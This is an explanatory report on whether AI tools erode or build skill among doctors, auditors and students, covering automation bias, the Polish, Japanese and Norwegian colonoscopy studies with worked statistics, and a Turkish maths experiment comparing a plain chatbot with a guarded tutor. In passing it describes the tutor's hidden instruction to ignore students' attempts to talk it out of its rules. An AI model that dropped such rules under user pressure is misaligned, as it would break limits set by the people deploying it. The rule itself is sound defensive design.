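# When AI tools build or erode professional skill: cases from healthcare, education, finance and public services

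## What it means for an AI tool to build or erode skill

People in hospitals, schools, banks and government offices now do much of their work with software that recommends decisions, predicts outcomes or drafts text. Some of this software uses machine learning to derive its rules from past examples, and some applies rules that people wrote by hand. Both kinds can change their users' skills. A doctor who has read thousands of scans with a detection tool may have become better at reading scans, or may now read them worse than before when the tool is off. Employers, teachers and regulators have reason to care which has happened, because systems break down, contracts end, and somebody has to notice when the software is wrong.

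### Performance with the tool and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the tool is available. Unaided performance, which is the direct measure of skill, is how well the same person does it without the tool.

Professionals can get better at a task with an AI tool while getting worse at it without one. In an invented example, a tax office gives an inspector sets of 100 returns, each containing one known error. In January, before the office has an AI tool, the inspector finds 70 of the errors. In February, a new tool starts to highlight suspicious entries, and the inspector finds 80. By December, the inspector finds 85 with the tool. Then the tool crashes for a day, and the inspector finds 60 in a new set of equal difficulty. The inspector's unaided score has fallen by 10 since January, but a manager who looked only at the monthly totals would see steady improvement.

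Suppose also that the tool's highlights alone covered 90 of the errors in December. The office can truthfully report that results were better with the tool than without it, but not that the inspector and tool together decide better than either does alone. The inspector must have dismissed at least five correct warnings. The inspector's own skill also declined. People often confuse these three findings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

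Real experiments have produced similar gaps. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis of research on generative AI, in which several studies found that people performed better while they had access but had no advantage, or did worse, once they lost it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. Participants asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked for help did worse after the assistant was removed. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which could explain part of the difference. The more useful finding is that later skill was more closely related to how much reasoning participants kept doing themselves than to how often they asked for help. But this was a short experiment on an unfamiliar task, so it is weak evidence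 about someone with twenty years of practice.

People also cannot reliably notice the gap between their performance with AI and their own skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reviews other experiments in which ChatGPT raised participants' scores on logical reasoning, but the participants overestimated how well they had done. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that such users are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

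### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, and never-skilling is the failure to acquire one because the tool did the work during the years of learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing these terms along with a third, mis-skilling, for people who come to reason badly by absorbing a tool's errors.

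Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use "upskilling inhibition" for roughly what others call never-skilling, and researchers in accounting often use "deskilling" for both the loss of a skill and the failure to form one. The difference matters for measurement. The tax inspector's January score gives the office a baseline for detecting a loss. A colleague who joined in March and has always worked with the highlights has no baseline, so the office could detect never-skilling only by comparing that colleague with people who learned the job another way. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as the more visible harm for this reason, and as the simplest to remedy in principle, by restoring the practice that the tool displaced.

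Veterans are at risk of never-skilling as well as deskilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience can still be a beginner with a rare disease. A tool that supplies the answer in those cases may stop the doctor from ever acquiring the missing knowledge.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, credits aviation researchers with describing it first. The inspector might mark a highlighted entry as false despite having the receipt that proves it correct (an error of commission), or might miss an obvious mistake because the tool didn't highlight it (an error of omission). Human advice can cause such errors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar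 extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

Automation bias affects decisions that people make while using a tool, so it can appear on the first day, well before any skill has faded. Its relationship to deskilling is disputed. Some of the articles that Natali and colleagues reviewed treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, and others treat it as a consequence. Both could be true. *AI as Teammate* argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, but that repeated delegation erodes skill. A person with less skill then has weaker grounds for contradicting the tool.

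### Deciding, advising and teaching

A tool's effect on skill depends heavily on its role in the work. One role is substitution, in which the tool decides and the person only enters data or passes on the result. At a supermarket till, for example, the cashier keys in the value of a banknote, the machine works out the change, and the cashier hands it over.

A decision aid is a tool that recommends an action but leaves the decision to the user. A satnav, for example, recommends a route, which the driver can ignore if they see that the road ahead is flooded. Ignoring the recommendation is called an override.

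A language-learning app can teach by having the learner do a task and then responding to the attempt. For example, it gives the learner a sentence to translate, marks the wrong verb ending and explains the rule.

These roles depend more on how people use the software than on the software itself. The same chatbot can write a student's essay, comment on a draft or quiz the student about the reading. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) makes this point about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and focuses on how people interact with AI rather than whether they have it. The paper also identifies the difficulty that learners have to judge for themselves whether the help leaves them enough of the thinking to practise on. This is hard for someone who doesn't yet know what the task requires. Roles can also drift. For example, a driver who has stopped looking at road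 signs is in practice letting the satnav choose the route, even though they still have the right to override it.

Not every lost skill needs to be recovered. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine". Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a study of an accounting firm, that organisations must accept the erosion of obsolete skills to benefit from technology, and that trouble begins when essential ones erode. A skill is presumably essential if someone must still do the task when the tool is unavailable, or must use the same knowledge to recognise the tool's mistakes. By that test, mental arithmetic at the till is mostly not essential, but reading a scan is, at least for as long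 as hospitals rely on doctors to catch the software's errors.

### How skill fades, and how a tool might build it

Most current explanations go back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they couldn't automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

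Her first concern was lost practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of when and how far to adjust a control, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. When that operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual. Mental skills suffer too, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that later research on pilots found that automation leaves manual skills largely intact but degrades the ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

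Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators will also stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also hard to see by what standard a human is supposed to check a computer's decisions if the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task.

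The loss of feedback gets less notice than the loss of practice, but it may matter more in office work. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of a process develops only through use and through feedback on whether it worked. A person who sees the tool's answer first never commits to their own judgement, and so never learns from finding it wrong. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, describes the loss as one of "repetition, correction, and consolidation". Bainbridge saw that a computer's advice could have this effect as well as full automation, since an operator who follows the advice gets no practice in thinking the problem through. She also worried that later generations of supervisors could not be expected to have the skills of the first, who had run the plant by hand before it was automated.

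Fifteen years later, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton raised similar concerns about auditing. Large professional firms had promoted expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge, but almost entirely abandoned them within about a decade. Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance (1998) to explain why, and to predict how such systems affect the people who use them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions, which fall into three stages.

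The theory starts with reliance, in which users work the system's output into their own judgement. Novices rely on the system because they have no other way to do the task. Experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, the system is familiar and its reasoning resembles their own. Reliance becomes dominance when the system takes primary control of the decision. The theory predicts better decisions when user and system match, and worse ones when a novice uses a system designed for experts, with more risk the less expertise the user has. It also predicts that, in the long run, continued use deskills auditors in the area the system covers, and widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession. The 2022 extension adds a feedback loop in which experts who repeatedly leave cases to the system take what the paper calls "skill layoffs", decline towards the level of novices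 and become open to the same errors.

*How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) reports that the theory's claims about reliance have held up under a variety of conditions, but its claims about long-term harm have been studied much less. The evidence for long-term harm includes a comparison of auditors with similar experience, in which those who had worked with highly restrictive software could not perform certain audit tasks. This is suggestive, but firms that choose restrictive software may also hire and train differently from other firms.

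The 2018 paper doesn't treat the damage as inevitable, and much of it concerns tools that could build skill through feedback and explanation. A tool can respond to every attempt, while a busy supervisor responds to a few, and it can show a learner far more cases than turn up in one workplace. Early attempts to teach through explanations had modest results, and sometimes none. Designers did better when they matched the explanation to the user's level and grouped information on the screen the way experts do. Users' knowledge then moved measurably closer to that of experts. Sánchez warns, however, that a persuasive rationale that the software generates after the fact may raise a doctor's trust without improving the doctor's ability to tell good advice from bad.

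Laurah Turner, who directs AI in medical education at the University of Cincinnati, told Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, that AI leads to deskilling when it substitutes for mental effort but shows "sparks of potential upskilling" when it demands effort. Turner added that nobody had yet done the matched comparison needed to confirm this.

### Evidence and worry in 2026

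Direct evidence of lost skill was still scarce in 2026. Sánchez searched four databases that summer for research on physicians and diagnostic AI and found one study that measured unaided performance after routine AI use. In that study, detection rates fell among Polish colonoscopists. There is at least one more field study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a prospective trial using a quality measure from Norway's national endoscopy registry. The wider literature adds little direct evidence. Natali and colleagues' systematic review of medical deskilling included 22 articles, of which six reported interviews about people's attitudes and beliefs and the other 16 were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

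*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists, as evidence that AI tools erode skill, one disputed observational study in the field, an analogy with aviation, and some results that are small or only correlational. It weighs these against a large body of pooled results on earlier technologies that points the other way. The tally seems fair, but it doesn't show that AI tools are harmless to skill because, as Sánchez notes, researchers usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm.

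Many clinicians already worry about deskilling, even without better data on it. For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States between 11 and 14 March 2026. It found that 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling, or 74% overall. Wolters Kluwer sells information products to clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in what they think of rival AI tools. Ipsos asked about deskilling in general, but Scientific American reported the result as clinicians' worry about losing their own skills.

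The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, asked physicians separately about skill loss among trainees, colleagues and themselves. Of the 1,163 who answered, 88% had at least mild concern about skill loss. Counting only the top two points of a five-point scale, 70% were concerned about current students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Trainees may have more to lose, since they can fail to learn a skill at all, but physicians may also be underestimating their own risk. Concern about one's own skills was more common among physicians with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than thirty (21%).

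## Measuring skill before and after: the colonoscopy studies

Comparing someone's unaided performance before and after a tool is introduced shows the tool's effect only if nothing else changes in between. Hospitals can rarely arrange that, because their patients, staffing and schedules change from month to month. Colonoscopy shows how much this matters. It has a standard measure of doctors' performance, and several research teams have used such measures to look for deskilling.

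### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera along the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The doctor is looking for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they are not removed. AI detection tools analyse the video live and put a box around anything that resembles a polyp.

The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer before their next examination. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) put the reduction in risk at about 3% for each extra percentage point in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. If that held exactly, a lasting fall of six points would mean about 20% more of these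 cancers. For screening colonoscopies, the European professional society expects a rate of at least 25% and its American counterpart at least 35%.

The rate is an imperfect measure of skill. Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient really has, so the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It also counts a patient with five detected adenomas the same as a patient with one. Its link with cancer may be weaker with AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate predicts cancer probably because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. The extra adenomas detected with AI are mostly very small and were already in view, and it is unclear how much patients benefit from having them removed.

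### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures with the tool in place to give doctors time to get used to it.

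Before the doctors had the AI tool, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without the tool (145 of 648) and 25.3% when they used it (186 of 734).

With the tool, the doctors' rate was 25.3%, about three points below their earlier unaided rate. A hospital that started measuring only after buying the tool would have missed this loss. It would have compared 25.3% with the later unaided rate of 22.4% and credited the tool with a gain of about three points. Neither of these three-point differences is statistically significant. To measure changes in skill, an evaluator therefore has to collect baseline figures before anyone uses the tool.

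This was an observational study, although some reviews call it a randomised trial. The mistake is understandable because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT, which assigned screening patients to AI or standard colonoscopy according to the date. The equipment switched the tool on or off automatically, so patients who came for other reasons got whichever setting applied that day. This makes the comparison between AI and non-AI days fairly trustworthy. However, the evidence of deskilling comes from comparing unaided work in autumn and winter, and patients were not randomised between those periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether everyone in the later non-AI group had gone through the trial's randomisation.

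### How many colonoscopies it takes

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is six percentage points. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such a difference, is

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be quite small or very large.

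The same quantities show how much data an evaluator needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of colonoscopies in each period is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.060² ≈ 820

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The Polish study had slightly fewer than this in both periods. A fall of three points would take about 3,400 colonoscopies per period, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

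The 19 doctors averaged 42 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 34 in the second, and at the earlier pace one doctor would need almost five years to reach 820. With so few procedures, the 95% interval for the change in one doctor's rate extends about 20 points in either direction. Even if every doctor had got worse by six points, about a quarter of them would appear to have improved. In the study, four doctors' rates rose. A manager who used figures like these to decide which doctors needed retraining would be responding mostly to chance variation.

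The formula also treats each colonoscopy as a separate piece of evidence, although they all came from 19 doctors in four centres. If doctors or centres changed by different amounts, the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. The centres did differ a lot, as these figures from the published counts show:

| Centre | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
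| 1 | 29.4% (58/197) | 21.0% (33/157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43/198) | 20.9% (23/110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79/199) | 27.6% (53/192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46/201) | 19.0% (36/189) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall shrinks to 4.5 points and the 95% interval includes zero. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could reflect regression to the mean, because an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to be followed by a lower one. That could explain why the rate fell most at those two centres. It is a weaker explanation for why the rate fell at all four, unless chance had raised the earlier rate at every centre.

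### Other explanations for the fall

Differences between the patients seem to explain little of the fall. Men made up 45.4% of patients in the second period, up from 38.0%, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this should have raised the detection rate. The patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, and a three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller drop. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds ratio for the period after AI was 0.69, almost the same as the unadjusted 0.70.

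However, adjustment can only account for what the records contain, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients. The reason matters because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have been less likely to have adenomas than the patients the doctors saw in the autumn.

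The suspension affected workload too. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that this increase might have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found fewer adenomas. But these totals leave out screening colonoscopies, which had been suspended, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope, which would help to show whether doctors were rushing.

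The AI-assisted colonoscopies from the same busy winter don't settle whether the doctors had lost skill. Their detection rate was 25.3%, which is low for a tool of this kind. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Fewer adenomas among the patients, or less time to look for them, would lower the rate, but so would a loss of skill, since doctors who had become worse at looking would start from a lower level even with the tool on.

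Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short window because, they argued, the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change that quickly for unrelated reasons. The same reasoning makes a true loss of skill less likely. How hard doctors look could plausibly change in three months. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the tool, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A patient with a missed adenoma is no better off that day if the cause is a habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear rather than a lost skill. The difference matters to the hospital, because doctors might drop a bad habit within days of noticing it, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

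Several doctors responded in letters to the journal. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov brought up sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but don't count towards the adenoma detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more benign interpretation, in which doctors who can rely on the tool to spot polyps turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They thought this became unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

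In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and said that researchers still had to determine "whether this effect is genuine". They called for trials with careful control conditions. Much of the coverage was less cautious. Scientific American introduced the study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", although Mori said in the same article that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

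### Two studies that found no lasting loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They plotted the doctors' learning curves using cumulative sums, which are running totals that rise or fall as results beat or miss a target. A lasting change in performance appears as a change in the curve's slope.

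Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over the three years. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced got better at finding them without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. The high detectors' improvement is impressive because regression to the mean should have lowered their rates.

Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for ordinary reasons, and the centre had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Good doctors might have improved faster without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study (2025), calls the findings reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. (It also says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since that study had none.)

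More worryingly, Henry and East noted that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the tool might distract doctors with trivial lesions. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argued that such large lesions (the cancers averaged 20.6 mm) would be hard to miss either way, so the two groups of patients probably differed in a way the matching had not captured. This is plausible, but if patients with more disease tended to end up in the rooms without AI, unaided detection would look better than it was. The trend over time would still be sound as long as that imbalance stayed constant, but the published summary doesn't establish that it did.

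*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest study to a replication, and Mori was again one of the researchers. In the study, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

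Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three, so a lasting fall of six points looks unlikely for these doctors. Three improved and three got worse.

The seven less experienced doctors' combined rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of the rise came from doctors with higher rates doing a larger share of the colonoscopies. In the last phase, three doctors with below-average rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies, while two with above-average rates did 112 and 132. If each doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's figure would still have risen to 35.8%. The researchers' model, which accounts for differences between doctors, showed no significant change. Any hospital that compares departmental averages over time can mistake the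 effect of staff leaving or changing their hours for a change in skill.

The trial was also too small. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard sample-size formula gives about 1,370. The less experienced group performed only 476 in its final phase. A modest gain or loss among these doctors could easily have gone unnoticed.

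Both the Polish and the Norwegian results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the tool. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and the researchers suggest that some may have been averse to using it. The Polish kind of measurement is more relevant to a hospital worried about a sudden outage, because its doctors will have been using AI until the outage starts.

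### Choosing a design

A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest way to look for a change in skill, and often the only one available to a single hospital. But anything else that changed at the same time, such as a suspended screening programme, can produce the same result.

Random withdrawal solves part of this problem. An evaluator switches the tool off on randomly chosen days, or for randomly chosen staff, so that patients and workload should be similar with and without it. Experimenters in schools have also taken AI help away before a test. But withdrawal alone shows how much worse people do without the tool today, not whether they used to do better, so evaluators still need a baseline or a comparison group. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in a random order. Deskilling is particularly hard to measure this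 way, because a doctor who starts with AI may carry any loss of skill into the period without it.

Outages are realistic tests because they remove the tool without warning, but they are usually too short. The four Polish centres together did about 15 of the relevant colonoscopies a day in the second period, so they would have needed an outage of nearly two months to reach 820. A cyberattack or network failure is also likely to disrupt much else in the hospital, which makes it hard to attribute a fall in detection to lost skill.

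The strongest design includes people who never had the tool. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a study in which the US Veterans Health Administration sent AI devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities and not to 97 others. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The facilities without AI show how much detection changes when nobody has introduced the tool, which the Polish study did not measure. Across some 227,000 colonoscopies, that change was less than a percentage point, although four clinics could easily see a larger one over six months.

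Budzyń and colleagues suggested that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because using it had weakened the unaided work of doctors in the control groups. That can't explain the gain in the veterans' study, which was measured against facilities that never had the devices. However, the study measured assisted performance, and Jason Dominitz, who led it, told GI & Hepatology News that deskilling remained an open question. Switching the devices off for a few weeks at the 42 facilities would have done much to answer it. But the Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy devices for every facility, and once they are in use there will be no unexposed doctors left to compare. An organisation that plans to introduce a tool in stages can avoid losing this comparison by measuring unaided performance everywhere before the last group receives the tool.

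A never-exposed group is even more important for detecting never-skilling, because trainees have no baseline. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials in which AI raised detection by trainees and other less experienced doctors by about seven points, but none of the trials tested the doctors later without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six doctors performed after training. The three doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other three, which is the opposite of what never-skilling would produce.

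The published interval for that difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on the 6,000 patients and makes the result look more certain than it is, because the study compares only three doctors with three others. Nothing indicates that the doctors were randomly assigned to train with or without AI. If doctors' detection rates naturally vary with a standard deviation of five points, two groups of three will commonly differ by about four points even if training has no effect. A study of this question needs many more doctors, even if each contributes far fewer patients.

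Smaller departments can instead test doctors on recorded video in which experts have already marked every polyp. Every clip can include a polyp, whereas more than seven in ten colonoscopies in the Polish clinics found no adenoma. Changes in patient mix also don't affect the comparison if the clips used before and after are equally difficult. Altal and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas, which implies that they find about 74%. If one doctor's detection rate fell from 74% of known polyps to 58%, about the same proportional loss as in Poland, around 130 clips before and 130 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Departments can similarly test whether doctors catch the tool's mistakes by seeding its output with known errors.

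Video can't test how well a doctor handles the camera or exposes the folds of the bowel, and doctors who know they are being tested may look harder than they would at the end of a long clinic. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals also record performance with and without AI separately during routine work, and schedule regular periods with the tool switched off. These periods would give doctors practice. If the whole department's figures were pooled over several years, they could also provide the several hundred unaided colonoscopies needed for a reliable comparison.

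## Choosing between answers and hints: experiments with students

In schools, researchers can give a tool to randomly chosen classes and then have every student sit the same exam without it, a comparison they can rarely make in hospitals. Most students are learning the skill for the first time, so these experiments test for never-skilling, whereas the colonoscopy studies mostly looked for skills that experienced doctors had lost. Some of the school experiments also compare two versions of one tool, which can inform a choice every buyer faces between a tool that gives people answers and one that helps them find their own.

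### A mathematics experiment in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. In autumn 2023 they ran four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes, covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

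Only the practice period differed between groups. Control classes used textbooks and notes. A second group of classes also had laptops with a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version with the same model and screen but much longer hidden instructions. Staff watched to make sure nobody opened another website.

The table gives average scores out of 100. For the chatbot groups, each figure is the control average plus the effect the researchers estimated after adjusting for students' earlier grades and other differences.

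| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version raised them by 127%. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% below the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

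The 17% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%. The researchers' simpler, preregistered comparison gives a loss of 11%. Both analyses find harm, though, and it would be hard to attribute this to existing differences between classes, since the school assigns students to ordinary classes at random.

The tutor version, which had the solution to every problem, removed this harm but produced no clear gain in skill over practising with a textbook. Students who used it scored an estimated 0.4 points lower on the exam than the textbook group, with an interval from about three points lower to two points higher. The study could have missed a small benefit, but not one close to the 36-point improvement seen during practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, offered a partial explanation in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math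 learning*: "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering".

### What the instructions contained and how students responded

The plain chatbot was GPT-4 with a few sentences of instructions to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. When a student asked for the answer, the chatbot usually gave it.

The tutor version had to ask for the student's work so far before giving help. It had to explain mistakes and give as little information as possible at first, adding more only if the student still struggled. It could give the next step but never the full solution, and it had to ignore attempts to talk it out of these rules. If a student proposed an answer, the tutor would say whether it was right.

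Teachers also wrote notes for each problem. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes gave the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. If a student hadn't started, the chatbot was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student said the slope was 2, the chatbot was to warn them that they had read the number off the equation before rearranging it.

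So the tutor version differed from the plain one in two ways: it withheld the answers, and it knew them. The plain chatbot often didn't. When Bastani and colleagues asked it ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were wrong methods, and the rest were slips in arithmetic. (The students who used it averaged 42% in practice, so the student and chatbot together may have done no better than the chatbot alone. The comparison is rough, because graders marked the students' work against a rubric.)

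The exam losses could therefore have come from students learning wrong methods from the chatbot as well as from copying its answers. Bastani and colleagues think it was mostly copying. Where the chatbot tended to use a wrong method, its users did worse on that practice problem but not measurably worse on the matching exam problem. If they had absorbed the method, they should have done worse on both. Arithmetic slips also hurt practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although high-school students ought to catch slips more easily. This is good evidence, but separating the two explanations would have required a group with an accurate chatbot that gave answers freely, which the experiment lacked.

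The students' messages also fit the copying explanation. In the first session, students pasted in the question or asked for the answer in 67% of their opening messages to the plain chatbot, compared with 62% in the fourth. With the tutor version, the most common opening message by the fourth session was an attempted answer, followed by a request for help. Some of those attempts may have been guesses, since students could use the tutor to find out whether they were right. Being able to check an answer before handing it in probably explains part of the 127%.

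Students were poor judges of how the AI tools affected their learning, and a school relying on a satisfaction survey would have had reason to buy either one. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group or done worse on the exam. Those with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam than the control group, but they hadn't. In exchange for AI help, students with the plain chatbot were willing to give up about two minutes more exam time than the control group, and those with the tutor nearly four minutes more.

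The exam came right after the practice, so the experiment shows how much students learned from one session but gives little evidence of what they remembered at the end of the year.

### When accurate answers disappear

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to supplying the missing group. It reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. The assistant used GPT-5 and already had the correct solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it.

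In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. Pay did not depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for wrong ones, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

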